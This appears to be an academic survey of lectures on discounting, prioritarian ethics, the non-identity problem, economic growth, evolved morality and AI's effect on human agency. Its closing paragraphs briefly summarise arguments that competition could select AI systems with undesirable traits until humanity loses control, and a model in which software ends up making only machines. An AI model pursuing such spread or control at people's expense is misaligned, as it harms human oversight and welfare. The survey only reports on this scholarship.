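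Gollier also disagrees with Fleurbaey's proposal to separate inequality aversion from risk aversion, because behind such a veil of ignorance, being born into a poor generation is just one more risk. Fleurbaey had doubted that inequality between people can be treated this way. A person may accept a chance of being poor in exchange for a chance of being rich, but both outcomes are possible futures for that same person. Accepting that trade doesn't obviously justify making one actual person poor so that another can be rich.

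With these values and certain growth of 2%, the discount rate is 4%, so Gollier would discount the future almost as heavily as Nordhaus. Uncertainty about growth changes the rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that growth will be 2.33% a year for the next century and a 10% chance that it will be minus 1%, which averages 2%. How much is a sure $1,000 in 100 years worth today?

- If the economy grows, the people who receive the money will be rich, and it is worth $9.
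- If the economy shrinks, they will consume little more than a third of what we do, and it is worth $7,389.
- Weighted by their probabilities, these give $747, where certain growth of 2% would have given less than $20.

The effective discount rate is 0.29%. The main reason to save for the future is that people then might be badly off, and averaging the growth rates hides that possibility. But nearly all of the $747 comes from the case of lasting decline. If the probability of that case were 1% instead of 10%, with the same two growth rates, the present value would fall to about $83. The argument for a low rate is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of a risk that nobody can measure well. Gollier reaches a similar result with sudden shocks. A 1% chance each year that consumption halves lowers the discount rate for safe benefits from 3.82% to 0.71%.

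Cutting emissions is not a safe investment, though, and its benefits may be largest when people are rich or when they are poor. If the climate proves very sensitive to carbon, the damage will make people poorer and each avoided tonne will be worth more to them. Cutting emissions then works like insurance, which justifies a lower discount rate. If instead the main uncertainty is about productivity, a richer world will emit more and have more to lose, so the largest benefits will go to people who need them least, which justifies a higher rate. Economists measure this with a "climate beta", the percentage by which the benefit changes when consumption changes by 1%. With a safe rate of 1% and the extra 2 percentage points per unit of beta that Gollier thinks reasonable, the discount rate is 1% for a beta of 0 and 3% for a beta of 1.

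Estimates of this number vary widely. In the Durham talk, Gollier reported about 0.7 from Nordhaus's model and about minus 3.5 from another. He judged a value near zero likely, and concluded that a discount rate of 1–2% and a carbon value of around $200 per tonne were reasonable. But the survey cites his earlier estimate of close to 1 and calls for more research. Changing the discount rate by half a percentage point makes a large difference to the carbon value. The survey quotes official American estimates of $120 per tonne at 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. The Cato Institute, a think tank, reports that the US government's figure went from $42 under Obama to $7 or less in Trump's first term and then to $190 under Biden, and attributes much of the swing to discount rates.

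### Small inequalities and large ones

Orri Stefánsson's 2021 Parfit lecture is about the consequences of applying inequality aversion to welfare itself instead of money. Prioritarians do this, holding that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Many of them use the Atkinson function, with c now standing for welfare.

In *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, Stefánsson (2021) argued that an Atkinson prioritarian cannot hold two common opinions together. The first concerns two generations that are equally well off. The earlier one can make an investment that lowers its own welfare by less than 10% and gives the later one the largest gain possible. Most people would call this an improvement, at least if the earlier generation is comfortable. The second concerns Ann and Bob, whose welfare rises in step with their incomes. Many people with prioritarian leanings would rather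 both had £20,000 a year than Ann had £20,200 and Bob £19,820, because the unequal option adds only £20 in total.

The proof is in a joint paper with Jacob Nebel, and the formula shows why it works. Suppose a prioritarian would rather keep two people equal than have one lose 0.95% of their welfare and the other gain 1%. Their inequality aversion must then be more than about 5.3. At that level, apart from a constant factor, each person's score is −1/x^4.3, where x is their welfare as a multiple of its starting level. Everyone starts at −1. No gain can lift a score above 0, so nobody can add more than 1 to the total. But someone who loses about 15% of their welfare drops to −2, which subtracts 1. If half the population would lose any more than that, the prioritarian has to reject the change, even if the other half would become infinitely well off.

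The table in the lecture puts the threshold at 20%, because the general theorem behind it gives a safe but looser bound. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, also show that someone who rejects a 0.9% loss for a 1% gain must refuse any gain at all once half the population would lose 8%. (The lecture transcript has 0.1% in this example, evidently a slip for 0.9%.)

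Egalitarians, who object to some people being worse off than others, do no better if they weight each person's welfare by rank. Suppose they would never let someone lose 0.9 units so that the person ranked just above could gain 1. Each person's weight must then be less than nine-tenths of the weight of the person just below. After 10,000 ranks, the best-off person's weight is a fraction with more than 450 zeros after the decimal point. In Stefánsson's example, such an egalitarian would have 10,000 people take two extra units each, even if forgoing them would give a billion people in 2100 a gain of almost 7 × 10^449 units.

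The same mathematics creates a problem for many utilitarians, even though they simply add up welfare. They explain their dislike of unequal incomes by the diminishing value of money, since $100 does more for a poor student than for a billionaire. Suppose that, solely because of this diminishing value, they would not let one person lose $500 so that an equally wealthy person could gain $1,000, at any level of wealth up to $100,000. Then they must prefer two people with $75,000 each to one with $67,000 and another with $17 trillion. As Stefánsson noted, a fortune of that size might well be bad for society because of the power it brings, but that reason concerns how the two fortunes compare rather than how much each dollar does for its owner.

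He saw three options: give the worse off almost no priority when little is at stake, accept extreme priority when much is at stake, or reject these theories. He suspected that effective altruists would dislike the second, because many of them want some future people to have extremely good lives. Nebel and Stefánsson hope for a better theory but are pessimistic about finding one, and they would bet on utilitarianism if the small-scale preferences turn out to be unreasonable. According to Stefánsson, discounting the welfare of later generations makes the dilemmas worse.

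The first way out seems the easiest to accept. An inequality aversion of 5.3 is far above the 2 that Gollier uses, though his figure applies to consumption rather than welfare. A prioritarian who chose 2 would let one person lose up to about 0.98% so that another could gain 1%, and would refuse unlimited gains for half the population only if the other half stood to lose more than half their welfare. With an inequality aversion of 1 or less, the value of gains has no ceiling. This way out requires prioritarians to give up a firm preference about whether a loss of 0.95% outweighs a gain of 1%, and it is hard to believe that anyone has a reliable intuition about percentages of welfare that small. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that Parfit himself said prioritarians must simply use their judgement to decide how much priority to give, and if their judgement about such trade-offs is worthless, they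 have no basis for choosing 2 or any other number.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Fleurbaey, Gollier and Stefánsson all compare how well off people are without asking whether the same people would exist under each policy. In the distant future, different people would usually exist under each. Parfit describes an exception in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. A technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. We can assume that the victims would have been born even if the technician had checked the tank, so the technician has plainly harmed them.

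Climate policy is different because it affects who will exist. PhilEvents' *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024), the notice for Pummer's lecture, explains that a large cut in emissions would change how people live, and so when they conceive children. After a century or so, probably nobody alive would also have existed under business as usual. The people of the hotter world will have worse lives than others would have had in their place. But if their lives are worth living, they cannot complain that we made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have been born. The non-identity problem is to explain what is wrong with carrying on as usual if it makes nobody worse off.

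One could answer that an outcome with better lives in it is simply better, whoever lives them. Pummer wants to keep the idea that moral reasons come from the points of view of particular people. He also wants to keep the "procreation asymmetry", which is the common belief that we must not create miserable people but have no duty to create happy ones. His solution distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason can make an act obligatory. A justifying reason (he also calls it a permitting reason) cannot do that, but it can make an act permissible by defeating requiring reasons against it. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, the working paper behind the lecture, then makes three claims:

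- The suffering in a life is a requiring reason not to bring that life about.
- The happiness in a life is not a requiring reason to bring it about.
- The happiness in a life is a justifying reason to bring it about.

Under the third claim, the happiness a child can expect makes it permissible to have the child. Otherwise, having children would almost always be wrong, since every life contains some suffering.

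To apply this view to emissions, suppose that under business as usual each future person would have 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. If we cut emissions, different people would exist, each with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Both groups would have lives worth living, but the requiring reason against business as usual is four times as strong as the one against cutting emissions, and the happiness is the same either way. We are therefore required to cut emissions, even though doing so isn't better for any particular future person.

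Now suppose both groups would have 10 units of suffering, but one would have 100 units of happiness and the other only 20. Pummer's view does not require us to choose the happier future, because it never requires us to improve future lives merely by adding happiness. This is hard to accept, since most people would think we had done something wrong if we used up everything that makes life delightful and left our successors a painless but drab existence. Pummer's solution covers climate change fairly well, because much of the expected damage is suffering, but it does not cover every case in which a worse future replaces a better one.

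It would also weaken Greaves's reply to Fleurbaey. If the happiness of possible people permits us to create them but does not oblige us to, then the enormous number of people who might live is not by itself a reason that requires us to prevent extinction. The deaths of existing people would still be such a reason.

Nebel, Stefánsson's co-author, returned to the asymmetry in the 2025 Parfit lecture. According to OxTalks (2025), he used puzzles modelled on Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox to argue that the asymmetry contradicts other plausible principles about what we may and must do. In Parfit's paradox, adding happy people to the world without making anyone worse off leads by plausible steps to a conclusion that few accept. Nebel kept the asymmetry and proposed a view on which creating happy people is good but not obligatory. He used that goodness to resolve the puzzles.

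## What did the lectures say about growth, moral motives and AI?

The discount rates that Fleurbaey and Gollier discussed depend heavily on how fast the economy will grow. In the 2021 Atkinson lecture, Charles Jones asked where growth comes from and gave reasons to think that the steady 2% annual growth of the past century and a half may not last. Like Jones's lecture, Ingela Alger's in 2022, on why people have moral motives, and Daron Acemoglu's in 2024, on how AI is affecting people's control over their lives, were more about how the world works than how to value it.

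### Why growth needs more and more researchers

Jones starts with a property of ideas that Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for explaining. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and the stock grows only if people do research. The paper version of the lecture, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, expresses this as:

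growth rate of ideas = R^λ / A^β

R is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas. The number λ allows for duplicated work, and equals 1 if there is none. The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep ideas growing at the same rate for ever. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising:

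long-run growth rate of ideas = λ × growth rate of researchers / β

Economists call this theory "semi-endogenous" because research inside the economy produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Ideas then grow by about 0.33% a year in the long run. If the number of researchers stops rising when ideas are growing by 1% a year, that rate falls to 0.25% after a century and 0.1% after three centuries. People still have new ideas, but each further improvement takes longer.

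A β of about 3 fits the American economy, where research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. Computer chips show the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Jones and three co-authors estimated β for several technologies, with values from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. A slowdown would arrive much sooner with a high β. If ideas are growing at 2% a year and their long-run rate is 1%, growth falls halfway to that rate in 14 years when β is 3, but in 203 years when β is 0.2.

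### Growth that cannot be repeated

If growth depends on population in the long run, one might expect population to explain most of the past. Jones found that it explains less than a fifth of American growth since the 1950s:

| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
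| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Every source of growth in the table except population growth has a limit. Schooling rose by nearly a year per decade during the twentieth century, but the rise has already levelled off, and people cannot spend their whole lives in school. The share of workers in research cannot exceed 100%, and the gains from removing barriers to talented people end once the barriers are gone. When these sources run out, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain. At Gollier's inequality aversion of 2, growth that slow would by itself cut the discount rate from 4% to 0.6%.

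Jones calls the breakdown a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, and some of it is rough. The figure for talent comes from research on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, while another study found that American manufacturers had become worse at allocating resources. The 0.3 points for population depend on the assumption that income is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1/3, so that doubling the number of researchers eventually raises income by about a quarter. Jones mentions studies of migration that put this power between 0.7 and 1.3, though he suspects that they overstate it because they compare regions within a country. If the power were 0.9, long-run growth would be 0.9% a year, a much milder slowdown.

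### Fewer people, or automated research

Population may not keep growing. Between 2015 and 2020, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, and a population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. If the number of researchers shrinks at a steady rate, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. With β at 3 and ideas now growing by 1% a year, a research force that shrinks by 1% a year would never raise the stock more than 59% above today's level. A constant number of researchers would raise it that much in a century. Jones calls this future the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles away. For a longtermist, it would mean losing most of the future's potential value without any catastrophe. But the scenario assumes that low fertility will last for centuries, and fertility has changed greatly in the past hundred years.

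The world could still find many more researchers. Of more than seven billion people, fewer than ten million do research, and in 2016 women made up less than 12% of American inventors. As China, India and other countries develop, Jones can easily imagine there being three or even seven times as many researchers, which would eventually raise incomes by 44% or 91%. This would be another one-off gain, though it could take a century or more.

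Machines could also do the research. In one version of Jones's model, α is the share of research tasks that machines perform, weighted by importance, and the long-run growth rate of ideas is:

population growth rate / (β − α)

As α approaches β, growth becomes faster. Once α reaches β, steady growth is no longer possible, and income in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. If β were 2/3, α would reach it when machines did two-thirds of the research.

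With a β of 3, however, automating research is not enough to make growth explode, because α cannot exceed 1. If machines did all the research, long-run growth would rise only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, though the transition could bring a long period of faster growth. Growth would stay limited because human workers in the rest of the economy would still have to produce the machines. If machines replaced those workers too, they would increase in number as well as improve, and growth would explode even with a β of 3.

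Jones had doubts about this scenario. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have automated parts of research for a century, yet growth has not accelerated. One explanation is that progress depends on whichever essential tasks are hardest to improve, so automating the others helps less than one would expect. There may also be a best possible idea, and once machines found it they could only make more of themselves, an outcome Jones compared to the plot of a science fiction novel.

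In 2021, Jones said that replacing people in every task seemed "quite far-fetched", though according to an Open Philanthropy report he cited, many AI experts saw a real chance of it within a century. In a 2025 talk to the Public Affairs Council, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, he asked what AI might do to growth over the next 25 years.

Effective altruists also read the paper. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarised it on his blog. In *One Cold Link*, he expected its ideas to be unfamiliar to most people but thought that, if true, they "seem very important" for the economy's long-run future.

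### What if everyone did this?

Alger (2022), *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Altruism*, is the transcript of a lecture on what motives policymakers should expect people to have. Alger explained that economists had long recommended mainly material incentives, because their central theorem about efficient markets holds even if everyone is selfish. But such incentives can backfire if people have other motives. Researchers have proposed many, including altruism and the "warm glow" of giving, but disagree about how common each one is. Alger tried to narrow the list by asking which motives would survive natural selection, looking back perhaps several million years.

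The main result comes from a paper with Jörgen Weibull. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, showed that selection can favour people who value an action as follows:

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if everyone acted alike

The number κ (kappa) is the person's degree of morality. When it is 0, they are the selfish *Homo oeconomicus* of economics textbooks. When it is 1, they always do what would be best if everybody did it, much as Immanuel Kant said we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. *Homo moralis* covers the whole range, including both extremes.

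The prisoner's dilemma shows how the formula works. Two people each choose whether to cooperate, and receive these payoffs:

| Own choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

A selfish person defects, because defecting gives a payoff one higher whatever the other does. For a person with some morality, if the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3, which is both the actual payoff and the payoff if both cooperate. Defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ, because the person would get only 1 if both defected. Cooperating is at least as good once κ reaches 1/3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is again 1/3.

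Selection can favour this kind of person because people with the same preferences may meet each other more often than chance predicts. Let r be the probability that someone with a rare new preference meets another person who has it. In a population of defectors, who earn 1 each, a rare cooperator earns 3 with probability r and otherwise nothing, so cooperators spread if r is above 1/3. In a population of cooperators, who earn 3 each, a rare defector earns 4 − 3r on average, so defectors spread if r is below 1/3. The calculation is the same as in the previous paragraph, with r in place of κ. More generally, Alger and Weibull found that the stable degree of morality equals r. People with that degree of morality already choose what would be best for a rare newcomer, so no newcomer can do better.

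### What the result depends on

If people meet at random, r is zero and selfishness prevails. Alger and Weibull consider this unlikely, because people often deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their religion or values, and may have got their preferences from the same ancestors or teachers. These preferences can pass from one generation to the next through genes or culture. The model assumes a very large population in which people meet in pairs, have the same options, and know how common each preference is but not which one their partner has. Weibull has called these environments "starkly simplified" (OxTalks).

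The assumption that preferences are hidden matters a great deal, because when people can see each other's preferences, a preference can benefit the person who holds it by changing what others do. In a fishing example from *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger 2023), a spiteful person takes more fish, a selfish partner responds by taking less, and the spiteful person does slightly better than selfish people who fish with each other.

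Relatives usually know each other well, so for families Alger used a model in which people can see each other's preferences. Two grown-up siblings run separate farms, and whoever has the better harvest can help the other. Since siblings share half their genes, biologists would expect each to give the other's success about half the weight of their own. The model gives roughly that weight in mild conditions, but only about a fifth in very harsh ones. A likely reason is that people who can count on help have less reason to work hard. Alger suggested that this result might fit the early rise of individualism in north-western Europe. She also suggested that strong family ties may explain why some countries have little formal insurance, whereas people usually assume that the lack of insurance explains the strong ties. Both ideas are only conjectures, because these regions differ in many other ways.

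*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's central theorem and a way to repair it. But the result fails again if people can randomise their choices or settle into different roles. With randomised choices, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. This seriously challenges the claim that selection favours Kantian reasoning in particular.

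The two motives are easy to confuse, because in the prisoner's dilemma above an altruist who gives the other person's payoff a weight of 1/3 also cooperates. They differ when two hunters must each choose between a hare, worth 1 to whoever hunts it, and a stag, worth 2 to each if both hunt it and nothing to a lone hunter. If the other hunter is after a hare, even someone who cares equally about both of them will hunt a hare too, since hunting the stag alone helps nobody. Someone with a κ above 1/2 hunts the stag anyway, because that would be best if both did it.

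So *Homo moralis* may cooperate with a stranger without caring how the stranger's life goes, because the formula contains only the person's own payoff, actual and imagined. GPI's notice for the lecture also mentioned a concern for others (Global Priorities Institute), but this result does not establish one. It gives even less support for concern about strangers met at random, since r is then zero.

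The model does not cover future people, because they cannot do anything in return. A generation could still ask what its own life would be like if every generation had looked after the next, and conclude that it should save more. This would be a natural use of Kantian reasoning, but the model does not show that selection would favour it. Even a complete explanation of our motives would not establish which ones we ought to act on.

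### Acemoglu on human agency

In the abstract of *Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI* (2024), Acemoglu argues that agency, people's ability to make decisions that shape their own lives, is a fundamental value that faces two related threats. Societies increasingly prize one kind of talent, the analytical skill that universities teach, and developers of digital technology tend to sideline human beings. These attitudes reinforce each other. If analytical skill matters most, it seems natural to build machines that have more of it than people do and let them decide.

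Acemoglu blamed this combination for industrialised countries' widening gaps in income, status and political voice between people with and without degrees. He expected AI to widen these gaps further if developers prioritised artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), automated too much and left people with fewer decisions to make.

Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress* (2023), a talk about Acemoglu's book with Simon Johnson, makes the economic part of the argument easier to follow. According to the talk, economists tend to believe in a "productivity bandwagon", in which better technology leads firms to compete for workers and so raises wages. Acemoglu replies that this happens only if the technology makes workers more productive, and that institutions also have to help spread the gains. Suppose a call centre buys software that answers four-fifths of its calls.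 It can dismiss most of its staff and greatly raise its output per employee, but it has no reason to compete for workers. Software that helps employees solve harder problems would give it a reason, because an extra employee would be more valuable.

The remedy is therefore to change what AI is used for. In a 2023 lecture reported by MIT News, Acemoglu called the alternative "machine usefulness", meaning AI that helps people do their jobs better without replacing them. He warned that society was moving towards job replacement and more surveillance. It is less clear who would make this change, since a firm that saves money by replacing its staff has little reason to consider their agency.

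The argument also combines harms that may need different remedies. Taxes and benefits could narrow an income gap, but they would not give people back their decisions at work. If agency is a fundamental value, losing it is bad even when everyone becomes richer. But people often give up decisions willingly, such as when they let a navigation app choose the route, and doing so can itself be an exercise of agency. The argument is much stronger when an employer or a government makes that choice for them.

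This is a very different worry from the existential threats that concern many longtermists. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition could favour AI systems with undesirable traits until humanity lost control of its future. The harm in Acemoglu's abstract could come from systems that are no cleverer than people and do exactly what their owners want, so making AI easier to control would not prevent it. A longtermist would probably give this harm less weight than extinction unless the loss of agency became permanent, in which case the two worries would be hard to separate. Either way, both are reasons to question a race towards general AI.

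Jeffrey Ely's 2025 lecture, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, shared its title with a paper by Ely and Szentes (2024), who modelled an economy in which software divides output between new machines and goods for people. In their model, software that makes slightly too many machines spreads faster. Unless buyers can see exactly how each machine will behave, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines, leaving people nothing to consume. *The Selfish Machine*, a response to Hendrycks, gives a reason to doubt that real markets would go this way, since people can deliberately select AI systems for traits such as obedience, much as they have bred animals to be tame.
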